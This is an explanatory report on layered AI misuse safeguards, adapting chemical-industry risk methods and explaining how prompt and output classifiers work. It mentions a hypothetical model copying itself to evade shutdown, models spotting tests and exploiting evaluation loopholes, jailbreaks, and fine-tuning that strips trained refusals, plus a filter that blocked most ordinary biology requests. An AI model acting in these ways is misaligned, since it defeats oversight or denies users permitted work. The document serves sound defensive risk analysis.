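# Which AI Safeguards Still Work When a New Pathway to Dangerous Capabilities Appears

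## Layers of protection, bow-tie diagrams and the causes they leave out

AI safeguards are measures that developers, suppliers and governments use to keep artificial intelligence from contributing to serious harm, such as filters that block dangerous questions and checks on who buys synthetic DNA. Each one acts somewhere along a pathway, a sequence of steps by which a person or an AI system could cause that harm. New pathways keep opening as people modify existing models, connect them to other software and build new scientific tools, and a safeguard designed for one pathway may do nothing on another. Safety engineers in the chemical industry have worked on a related problem for decades, and two of their methods, layers-of-protection analysis and the bow-tie diagram, show which barriers stand between a cause and a harm and help reveal whether one fault could defeat several of them.

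A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training sets; anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and get answers back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, which changes its behaviour. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block.

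### Layers-of-protection analysis

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis in the 1990s to settle a recurring argument about how many safeguards a plant needs. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, turned their practice into a handbook, *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). According to the handbook, teams had sometimes decided by emotional appeal, and occasionally the loudest or most persistent person won.

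What replaced the shouting is deliberately rough arithmetic. Analysts use order-of-magnitude estimates and conservative rules, as AIChE describes the method, and they take cause–consequence pairs one at a time: this particular cause, leading to this particular harm. The cause is the initiating event, the smallest combination of failures or errors that sets an accident sequence going, and the analyst estimates how many times a year it happens. Then come the independent protection layers, each of which could stop the sequence by itself. Every layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance from 0 to 1 that it fails when somebody needs it. The frequency of the harm is a product:

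frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Suppose that 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, a petrol tank would overflow during filling if nothing intervened. An alarm prompts an operator to stop the flow, and this layer fails 1 time in 10. A separate automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If that is more often than the company has decided to tolerate, it adds a layer or improves an existing one.

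Teaching slides from Purdue University show the same calculation as a tree that forks at each layer. If the layer works, the sequence ends, so an accident happens only if every layer fails.

Strictly, the chance that both layers fail is the chance that the alarm fails times the chance that the shut-off fails *given that the alarm has already failed*. An analyst can use 0.01 for the shut-off only if the alarm's failure doesn't change the shut-off's chance of failing. If both devices rely on the same gauge, and the gauge is what broke, each has a failure probability of 1 and the tank overflows once a decade.

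### What counts as a layer

In AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety*, a safeguard counts as a protection layer if it is effective (it prevents the harm when it works as designed), independent of the initiating event and of the components of the other layers, and auditable, so that someone can check it. People tend to neglect auditability. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, an AIChE conference paper on independent protection layers, describes teams that confirm effectiveness and independence during the analysis but leave auditability until someone has to do the audit, which may never happen.

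The accident at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, shows the harm this can do. The official account is *Buncefield*, published after the criminal trial by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major accident hazards. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into the depot's Tank 912. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stopped registering the rising level. Three alarms took their signal from that gauge, and none sounded because the reading never reached their trigger levels. An independent switch, set above the alarms, should have closed the valves automatically, but it was inoperable. Its check lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the contractors had not fitted one because they seem to have thought it was there to stop tampering. Petrol began to spill at 5:37. The vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring more than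 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

That tank had three alarms and a shut-off. None of the alarms counted as a layer of protection against a stuck gauge, so the shut-off was the only layer, and it would have failed an audit.

A safeguard's value depends on the cause it faces, so analysts have to score it separately for each cause. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) does this for a Buncefield-type explosion, using figures representative of the many industry studies that Chambers had reviewed for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The tank has an alarm that an operator responds to, a level check by a second operator, and an automatic trip, each with a failure probability of 0.1 at best. The calculation also includes the probabilities of calm weather (0.03) and delayed ignition (0.8), both of which are necessary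 for such an explosion.

| What goes wrong | Times a year, while a tank is filling | Alarm's chance of failing | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.014 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Operators line up the wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Operators miscalculate the free space | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Ship delivers too much | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Inlet valve fails open | 0.003 | 1 | 0.7 |
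| All five | | | 22 |

The gauge fault is about eighteen times rarer than lining up the wrong tank, but it contributes more than half as much risk because it also disables the alarm. Chambers's target is 0.1 explosions per million years. To meet it, an analyst who looked only at the worst row would ask for one more layer that fails no more than 1 time in 60. Adding up all five rows tightens that limit to about 1 in 220. Chambers has seen many studies that considered only one cause, taken from a single line of a hazard review.

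Practitioners also make mistakes about independence. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined in detail seven of the analyses that British fuel sites sent to the regulator after the Buncefield accident. Some handled the dependence between causes and layers inconsistently. Others split an initiating event into components and multiplied their probabilities as if they were unrelated, which may have produced frequencies that were far too low. *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (2023), a case study of butane tanks, warns that the method's simplifying assumptions, including independence, can also lead companies to overdesign. The engineers in the British review made their errors even though they were analysing a familiar kind of tank after a well-known accident, and a regulator was reading the results.

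### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows all the causes and consequences of one event on a single page. This "top event" is the moment when control is lost. It sits at the knot in the middle, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. The analyst draws barriers on each line between a cause and the top event that should prevent that event, and barriers on each line to the right that should limit the damage. AIChE also marks "barrier decay mechanisms", the ways a barrier degrades, and the controls that keep the barrier in order.

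In a bow-tie diagram of Buncefield, the top event would be petrol escaping from the tank. The stuck gauge goes on the left as a cause, and the automatic switch is a barrier on the line between them. The missing padlock is that barrier's decay mechanism. The explosion and the groundwater pollution go on the right as consequences. The barriers against pollution were a retaining wall around the tank and the drains and catchment areas beyond it, and both leaked.

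Most bow-tie diagrams contain no numbers, but they combine easily with layers-of-protection analysis, because each calculation in that analysis covers roughly one path across the diagram, from one cause through the knot to one consequence.

For AI misuse, a workable top event is that a person or agent who would cause mass harm gains a usable dangerous capability. The left side of the diagram shows ways of getting that capability, such as jailbreaking a model behind an API or fine-tuning an open-weight one. The right side shows the steps still needed to turn the capability into casualties, and whatever might interrupt them.

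### Causes nobody listed

Layers-of-protection analysis and bow-tie diagrams both start from an existing list of causes. According to AIChE, the scenarios in a layers-of-protection analysis come from a separate technique for identifying hazards. Often that technique is a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or level departed from the design. Chambers describes the list of causes from such a study as "possibly incomplete". Any cause missing from the list is left out of both the diagram and the calculation, which is equivalent to setting its frequency to zero.

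The simple tank overflows a calculated 0.0001 times a year. If its floor also corrodes through once in a hundred years, an illustrative figure, petrol escapes 0.0101 times a year, about a hundred times the calculated rate. The listed safeguards would not stop the leak, because a high-level alarm does not react to a falling level and shutting off the inflow does not plug a hole. An alarm ten times as reliable would therefore cut the calculated overflow rate by 90 per cent but the total escape rate by less than 1 per cent.

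Engineers know about this problem and have ways to address it. Chambers recommends searching for causes again once the first list is complete. CCPS reports that several companies found new safety issues by applying layers-of-protection analysis to mature plants that had already been reviewed many times. AIChE lists "management of change" as a core attribute of a protection layer, which in practice means that whoever alters the plant must revisit the analysis.

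These answers work fairly well for a fuel depot. Chambers typically finds three to five credible causes per study, the physics of petrol does not change, and the operator decides when to alter the pipework. An AI developer is in a weaker position on all three counts. Another company may open a new pathway by changing its product, or a stranger may open one by fine-tuning a downloaded model, and neither has any duty to revisit the developer's analysis. Some of the causes are also people, who look for a path with no barrier.

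Adversaries also change the failure probabilities, because they adapt to safeguards and physical hazards such as petrol do not. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. An analyst who assumes that every attack has the same independent odds of success will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach, since attackers can use what they learn from their first hundred failures to improve the next attempt.

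### Earlier uses in AI

AI risk researchers adopted the bow-tie before most AI companies had written plans for managing catastrophic risks. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and recommended the bow-tie as a simple way for developers to examine their controls. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) In one of their two examples, a model copies itself during or just after training. The causes on the left include the model having access to extra hardware or persuading someone to provide it, and the barriers include isolating the machines from outside networks and requiring several people to authorise access. The possible consequences on the right include copies evading the off-switch or going unnoticed,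 and the barriers include automated detection of copies and an incident response plan.

In their other example, the top event is users getting around an API's request limits, and one consequence is that those users train other models on the many outputs they collect. Koessler and Schuett add that researchers had already trained models this way, presumably legally. If so, the consequence did not require the top event, and a company could have perfected every barrier in the diagram and still had its model's outputs used to train someone else's model.

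Koessler and Schuett acknowledged that bow-tie analysis often makes existing knowledge explicit rather than generating new knowledge. A diagram can therefore leave out causes that its makers don't already know about. They also advised companies to update their diagrams as circumstances change.

By December 2025, researchers had moved from borrowing single techniques to trying to model the whole route from hazard to harm. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers' capability tests are only inputs to such a risk model, since a test score is neither a likelihood nor an amount of harm. They find that published scenarios usually cover one domain, such as cyberattacks, and rarely the full chain of steps. They also find that published estimates tend to overlook how the probability of one step depends on another. The top event in their own bow-tie is humans losing control of a powerful AI agent.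 The barriers on the left are adversarial testing for anomalous behaviour, limits on computing power, and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. Those on the right are internationally coordinated shutdown protocols, human oversight and prepared incident response.

One of the causes in that diagram is "AI develops emergent capabilities", meaning abilities nobody planned for. Including this cause is sensible, but the entry doesn't name a particular ability, so nobody can say which barrier would stop it, and testing has to discover the ability first.

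Testing has become less dependable for that job. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined the frameworks of leading developers and found that they relied on workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, with no systematic method for identifying hazards.

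### System-theoretic process analysis

Another limitation of bow-tie diagrams, according to Koessler and Schuett, is that they assume a linear causal chain and leave out interactions among causes, consequences and controls. They give competition between AI companies as an example of a risk that does not fit. Rivalry may bring a dangerous release forward and weaken the checks on it at the same time, and a diagram with separate lines cannot show these effects together.

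Mylius and several other researchers propose a remedy called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and the car industry. It is based on the premise that accidents can result from how parts interact, even when no part has failed. Mylius divides the analysis into four stages.

1. Analysts define the system's boundary, the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
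2. They map the controllers (people, teams or programs), the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. They ask of every command whether a hazard could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out what could bring each of these unsafe commands about.

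Koessler and Schuett use an example from the method's handbook, an aircraft's brakes, to show the kind of cause it can identify. Landing is unsafe if the automatic system brakes too little and the crew does not brake by hand. One possible cause is that the wheel-speed signal drops briefly to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so two separate controllers both get the wheels' motion wrong. Someone counting layers would have counted two controllers and missed that one signal could cause errors in both.

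For AI, Touzet and colleagues sketch a release process in which an automated checker approves a disguised harmful request and the human override comes too late. A bow-tie diagram would show the checker and the override as two barriers in a row. An analyst using STPA would also examine the delay between them.

The evidence that STPA finds more causes is encouraging but limited. Mylius applied it to one scenario and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. According to Google, finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Koessler and Schuett are less enthusiastic because the technique is laborious, has no standard procedure, and may find different causes rather than additional ones. They suggest starting with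 a bow-tie and using STPA only for the complicated parts.

STPA handles missing causes better, because the analyst starts with the loss and generates causes by asking fixed questions, relying less on what workshop participants happen to remember. But in Koessler and Schuett's account, the system under analysis may include only parts over which the organisation has some control. A developer that has published a model's weights has no control over who fine-tunes them next, so that pathway falls outside the analysis. The analyst can still start from the loss and work out what must be present for each safeguard to act, whether that is a particular pathway, a resource that the harm requires, or the harm itself.

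## How to tell what a safeguard is tied to

Eleven familiar kinds of safeguard appear on the AI bow-tie, some to the left of its top event and some to the right. The top event is gaining a usable dangerous capability.

### The safeguards on the diagram

One line on the left runs through a model that a developer keeps on its own machines. Someone who wants dangerous help from it first needs an account, and the developer may check who the applicant is (user vetting). The interface has its own checks, such as a cap on how many requests a customer can send. A prompt filter scans each request for signs of danger. The model may refuse because its developer trained it on examples of refusals, and an output filter scans whatever it writes before the customer sees it.

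A second pathway starts when someone downloads an open-weight model. Anyone who fine-tunes the model on their own computer bypasses the account check, the interface and the filters. The trained refusals come with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. The effects of training-data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the text a model learns from, also come with the weights.

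Thieves may try to copy the weights of a closed model, which weight security is meant to prevent. Other people may try to train a strong model of their own, but this takes many advanced chips, and governments can restrict who buys them. An agent might also reach the top event by itself or on somebody's instructions. The barriers there are limits on what it can access, such as which programs it may run and which websites it may visit.

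The right side covers the steps between having a capability and causing casualties. Someone with a design for a dangerous virus needs DNA to build it, and suppliers can screen orders. If an outbreak starts anyway, medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs reduce the number of people who fall ill. Someone with a method for breaking into a power company's computers needs a flaw the company has not fixed, so software patching belongs on this side. Limits on agents appear here again because an agent that knows how to attack a power grid still needs a connection to it.

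### Three questions

An analyst cannot tell from a barrier's place on the diagram what will happen to it when somebody finds a new pathway. Three questions help:

1. What must an actor pass through to meet this safeguard?
2. Could the actor reach the same harm without passing through it?
3. If a new pathway appeared tomorrow, would the safeguard need changing?

The first question should have a concrete answer, such as an account, a file, a chip or a parcel. To find it, the analyst has to look at the safeguard from the attacker's side. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how cybersecurity specialists already do this in threat modelling to identify assets and trust boundaries.

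A safeguard is pathway-bound if it acts only on a particular pathway, so a new pathway can bypass it. It is resource-bound if it guards something required for the harm, whichever pathway leads to the harm. It is outcome-bound if it detects, limits or repairs the harm itself, whatever the cause. The three names are new to this report, but the ideas are older.

A prompt filter applies only to requests sent to one developer's service, and an actor could get the same help from any other model that is good enough. When a new pathway opens elsewhere, someone has to build another filter there, which may not be possible. DNA-order screening is different because the supplier receives the order whichever model helped with the design.

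| Safeguard (side of the diagram) | What must an actor pass through? | Same harm without it? | Would a new pathway require a change? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output filters (left) | One developer's hosted model | Yes, with another capable model | Yes | Pathway-bound |
| Interface checks (left) | One way into that model | Yes, even with the same model through another interface | Yes | Pathway-bound |
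| Trained refusals (left) | The model as its developer trained it | Yes, with a fine-tuned copy | Yes | Pathway-bound |
| Training-data filtering (left) | A gap in the model's knowledge | Yes, if the actor can fill the gap or use another model | Only if the pathway supplies the knowledge | Resource-bound while the knowledge is hard to find |
| User vetting (left) | An account with the developer | Yes, once an equally capable model is free to download | Only if the pathway needs no account | Resource-bound while capable models are scarce |
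| Weight security (left) | The machines that store the weights | Yes, once an equally capable model is free to download | Only if the pathway needs no stolen weights | Resource-bound while capable models are scarce |
| Chip controls (left) | Enough chips to train or run a strong model | Yes, if a small model will do | Only if the pathway needs few chips | Resource-bound, less so as models get cheaper |
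| Limits on agents (both) | The agent's connections to the outside world | Yes, with a different agent | Only if the agent gains another way to act | Resource-bound for that agent, pathway-bound beyond it |
| DNA-order screening (right) | A supplier of synthetic DNA | Yes, if the actor finds a supplier that does not screen, or another source | Its place, no; its list of threats, perhaps | Resource-bound |
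| Software patching (right) | A flaw in the target's software | Yes, through another flaw | No, if the attack uses the same flaw | Between resource-bound and outcome-bound |
| Medical countermeasures (right) | The illness itself | Yes, with a disease they do not cover | No, if the disease is the same | Outcome-bound |

Patching is the one row that is hard to classify. It is resource-bound because the attack needs an unrepaired flaw. But repairing software quickly also limits the damage from any intruder, including one who has never used AI, and in that respect patching resembles a vaccine.

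The last column doesn't rank the safeguards. A good filter on the most popular chatbot may stop more attempts this year than patchy DNA screening, which also does nothing about cyberattacks.

The column does matter when someone counts layers of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, recommends several layers of imperfect safeguards that fail independently. User vetting, interface checks, prompt filters and output filters look like four such layers, but all four are certain to fail against someone who has downloaded the model, just as all three alarms at Buncefield were once the gauge had stuck.

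Some new pathways remove what a safeguard acts on. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological foundation models, which learn from biological data, cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. A developer cannot fix this by making refusals more robust. The review concludes that safety depends mostly on controls outside such models.

### Why the classes are matters of degree

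The qualifications in the table have a simple logical source. Write each pathway as the set of things an actor needs in order to follow it:

- hosted model: {account, jailbreak, laboratory skill, synthetic DNA}
- open-weight model: {download, fine-tuning, laboratory skill, synthetic DNA}

The two sets share laboratory skill and synthetic DNA, so a safeguard on either of those covers both pathways. Now suppose, for illustration, that a future agent could stand in for the skill. The new pathway is {agent, laboratory equipment, synthetic DNA}, and the only thing common to all three is the DNA. In general, if P₁ to Pₙ are the known pathways, the things that every one of them needs are

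N = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

where ∩ means "what these sets have in common". Adding a pathway can remove items from N but can never add one. A resource-bound safeguard can therefore drift towards being pathway-bound as people discover pathways, and it drifts back only if a pathway closes.

Engineers do a similar calculation with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. They look for minimal cut sets, which Touzet and colleagues define as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. If one failure appears in every cut set, preventing it blocks every route to the accident that the tree shows.

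User vetting and weight security are already becoming less tied to something an attacker needs. While only a few companies have a model that can do a given dangerous task, an attacker needs an account with one of them or a stolen copy. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls stop working once models become widely available, which can happen when a developer publishes the weights, a restricted model leaks, or someone else rebuilds it independently.

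Falling costs have the same effect on chip controls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A safeguard tied to that amount of computing power would have had to cover a handful of organisations at the start and dozens a few years later, with more to come.

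*Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that computing power alone is an increasingly poor guide for regulators to how risky a model is. It suggests, among other things, that officials identify the raw materials and datasets that various AI-assisted attacks need, and build safeguards around those. This means looking for whatever is still in N.

The three classes also don't line up with the two sides of the bow-tie, partly because the sides depend on which event the analyst puts in the middle. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) sketches a bow-tie with a model giving out information on how to create bioweapons in the middle. It puts training-data filtering and adversarial testing on the left, and customer checks and censoring of the model's output on the right. If the middle event were someone gaining usable capability,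 the customer checks and censoring would move to the left, because a person whom the developer turns away has gained nothing yet. The answers to the three questions stay the same whichever event is in the middle.

Even for a single top event, resource-bound safeguards appear on both sides, with chip controls on the left and DNA screening on the right. Teaching staff to spot fraudulent emails also belongs on the right, but it is pathway-bound because an intruder who comes in through an unpatched server sends no email. Only outcome-bound safeguards are always on the same side, the right, because the harm they act on comes after the top event.

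### Where a safeguard stands and how it recognises danger

Suppose every supplier of synthetic DNA screened every order against a list of known dangerous sequences. The check would be well placed, but a harmful sequence that resembled nothing on the list would still get through.

A safeguard can therefore fail because of its position, if an actor's route never passes through it, or because of recognition, if it can't tell a dangerous case from a harmless one when the actor arrives. The three questions mostly test position, so a safeguard that does well on them may still fail on recognition.

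*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing systems that many people share. One of them, "complete mediation", requires the system to check the authority behind every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The paper describes an impenetrable wall around whatever needs protection, with one door and a guard. It also advises skepticism about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. An AI developer has the same problem if it vets a customer in January and the customer sells the account by June.

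Complete mediation is a principle about where a safeguard is placed. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies it to AI agents and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, which makes it hard to achieve. Checking every payment an agent makes through an approved tool does little if the agent can also open a browser and pay there. The paper relies on isolating the agent to rule out other ways of acting.

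Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "fail-safe defaults", says that a guard should refuse everyone except those it recognizes as legitimate, rather than admit everyone except those on a list of suspects. If the guard wrongly refuses a legitimate user, the user complains and somebody fixes the fault. If a guard working from a list of suspects wrongly admits someone, normal use may never reveal the mistake.

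Many AI safeguards rely on lists or examples of known dangers. Prompt filters look for signs of these dangers, and some DNA screening matches orders against known sequences. Limits on agents can instead list what is allowed. Gipiškis and colleagues describe permitting only the network connections, programs and actions that an agent's job requires, and blocking everything else. This works for an agent that books meeting rooms but much less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list in advance every question the chatbot may answer.

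Outcome-bound safeguards can also fail if they depend on recognising the threat. A vaccine acts inside the body, which every pathogen that infects people must enter, but it prepares the immune system for particular pathogens and may not protect against a new one. A software patch closes a flaw to every attacker, including unforeseen ones, because it doesn't depend on recognising who is attacking.

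Saltzer and Schroeder made modest claims for their principles. They wrote that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and that proving a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. The designers of a bow-tie have the same difficulty with causes they have not listed. With a well-placed checkpoint, designers no longer have to anticipate every threat, but they do have to be right that every pathway passes through it.

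### Removing the hazard

Chemical engineers also asked whether a plant needed to have the hazard at all. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* contrasts the usual practice of adding protective equipment to a hazardous design with changing the design to reduce or remove the hazard, because "what you don't have, can't leak". A designer can use less of the hazardous material, replace it with a safer one, keep it in a less hazardous form, or do without the equipment that needs it.

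Kletz uses fire protection to show the difference. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive, so it doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or workers may remove it for maintenance and not put it back. A material that doesn't burn removes the possibility of fire. The safer choice may work less well. Helium purifiers used carbon cooled by liquid nitrogen, which could explode if too much oxygen got into the helium. Silica gel cannot burn, but it purifies less efficiently.

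*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI research pays too little attention to designing systems without points of hazard. Some measures come close to this in AI. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less to reveal when a filter fails. A company can deny its agent access to the payment system, so no one has to judge whether each payment is safe.

The comparison is weaker for training data because models can learn. According to a Frontier Model Forum report on safeguards for the most capable models, users can get round data filtering by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt or through fine-tuning. A model may also work out something dangerous by combining harmless pieces of its training data. And removing everything with a possible harmful use would make the model far less useful to doctors, scientists and security staff, a much greater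 loss than silica gel's lower efficiency.

Kletz did not promise complete safety either. Redesigns bring hazards of their own, and the principles are "aims, not panaceas".

### How other taxonomies sort safeguards

Existing taxonomies sort safeguards by what they do, where they sit in the technology, or when someone applies them. These categories suit a developer that has to assign the work to teams, but they group together safeguards that a new pathway would affect quite differently.

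The Frontier Model Forum sorts by function. Its five groups are:

- capability limitation, which keeps dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model
- behavioural alignment, which trains the model to refuse and to behave well when working alone
- detection and intervention, which includes filters
- access control
- support for the wider ecosystem, such as sharing information with governments.

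Access control here includes both identity checks on users and sandboxes that confine an agent. Someone with a downloaded model avoids the identity check, but a sandbox without gaps still confines the agent inside it, whatever other people do elsewhere.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, groups five practices into three levels. Training-data filtering and post-training techniques are at the model level, monitoring and access control at the deployment level, and pre-release evaluations at the governance level. Trained refusals are a post-training technique, so they share a level with data filtering. But refusals leave the dangerous ability in the model, where someone could recover it, while successful filtering forces that person to get the knowledge elsewhere.

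GovAI's governance level doesn't fit any of the three classes, because attackers don't have to get past an evaluation. GovAI describes evaluations as informing release decisions and safeguard design. On a bow-tie diagram, they belong with the controls that keep barriers working.

The other common ways to sort safeguards are by stage and by type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides technical safeguards into those that developers apply while building a model, those that operate during use, and those that help people monitor the wider ecosystem, such as tools for detecting AI-generated content. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a taxonomy from MIT, sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four types of control, including governance and technical security. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) examined how organisations had responded to real incidents and added four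 categories that the taxonomy lacked, which suggests that a list of safeguards drawn from documents can be incomplete.

The classification closest to these three classes comes from Bernardi and colleagues, who describe a chain of five steps: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. They call interventions on the first two steps "capability-modifying" and interventions on the last three "adaptation". They divide adaptation into avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm, and remedying its effects. In their running example, a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train people to recognise the emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that stolen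 files are worth less (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues expect capability-modifying interventions to become less feasible as more people can build advanced models. They also note that blocking a capability blocks its good uses, whereas a society that has adapted can leave more of the capability available. Much of their scheme applies here. Avoidance includes limiting access to resources that the harmful activity requires, and remedies are tied to outcomes.

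Their main distinction is a different one, however. They class both chip controks and prompt filters as capability-modifying, but a new jailbreak defeats the filter without reducing the number of chips anyone needs. They class both staff training against email attacks and a well-rehearsed plan for restoring a power grid as adaptation, but only the plan still helps if the attackers don't use email.

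The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological misuse also sorts safeguards by whether they apply to the model, the surrounding system or society. It raises a similar concern, that a company's own technical safeguards may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without any. Yet in July 2025 every member company's safety framework named refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, among other techniques, and both are pathway-bound. The brief still classed verifying users' identities as experimental or proposed.

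## Filters on prompts and outputs

Prompt and output filters are usually small AI models. They serve as a backup when a jailbreak gets past the larger model's trained refusals.

### From text to decision

Most filters work in four steps.

1. The filter takes in the request and, as the model writes it, the answer. Some filters take in the model's activations instead, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each piece of text.
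2. A classifier turns this input into a score, which rises with the estimated chance that the exchange is harmful.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold that the developer has set. Below the threshold, the user notices nothing.
4. Above it, the system blocks the request, passes it to a weaker model or flags it for a closer check.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines several of these options. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage filter that the company built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed the activations. During a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges on to the second stage, a separate text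 classifier. For those exchanges,

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × text classifier's score

Suppose the threshold were 2 (an invented figure) and the probe gave a score of 3. If the text classifier gave 1, the total would be 2.1 and the system would block the exchange. With a classifier score of 0, the total would be 1.65 and the exchange would go through. Across all traffic the filter flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, so the second stage cleared about 99 in every 100 that the probe passed on.

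Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers, and the mixed pair stopped more attacks. Two text classifiers trained on the same examples are more likely to miss the same attacks.

How the system handles a flagged request depends on the topic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a risky cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5.5 may go to the older Opus 4.8, while a request about virology or toxicology goes to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning outright. The checks cover files, search results and stored memories as well as what the user types.

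Developers can train a classifier without waiting for real attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, introduced a method that starts with a written set of rules, called a "constitution", about what to allow and what to block. The developer uses the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and blocked content, then trains the classifier on them. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate more examples and retrain.

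### Missed dangers and blocked work

A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because dangerous requests are so rare, even a good filter may block mostly harmless ones. If 10 requests in a million were dangerous (again an invented figure), a filter that flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic would block 500 requests in every million, and at least 490 of those would be harmless.

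In biology the two kinds can also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic expected its safeguards as a whole to trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions, but biologists would trigger them far more often.

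In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut diversions to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

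Commercial pressure of this kind mostly pushes towards looser filters because, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's guard, only the people wrongly turned away complain. Filters also make outside scrutiny harder. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or diverted some of their test prompts.

Telling users that a filter has acted also has a drawback. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an apology from Anthropic for launching Fable 5 with some safeguards that users could not see. The company had reasoned that visible safeguards have to be more robust because attackers can probe them. It warned that making the safeguards visible would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved.

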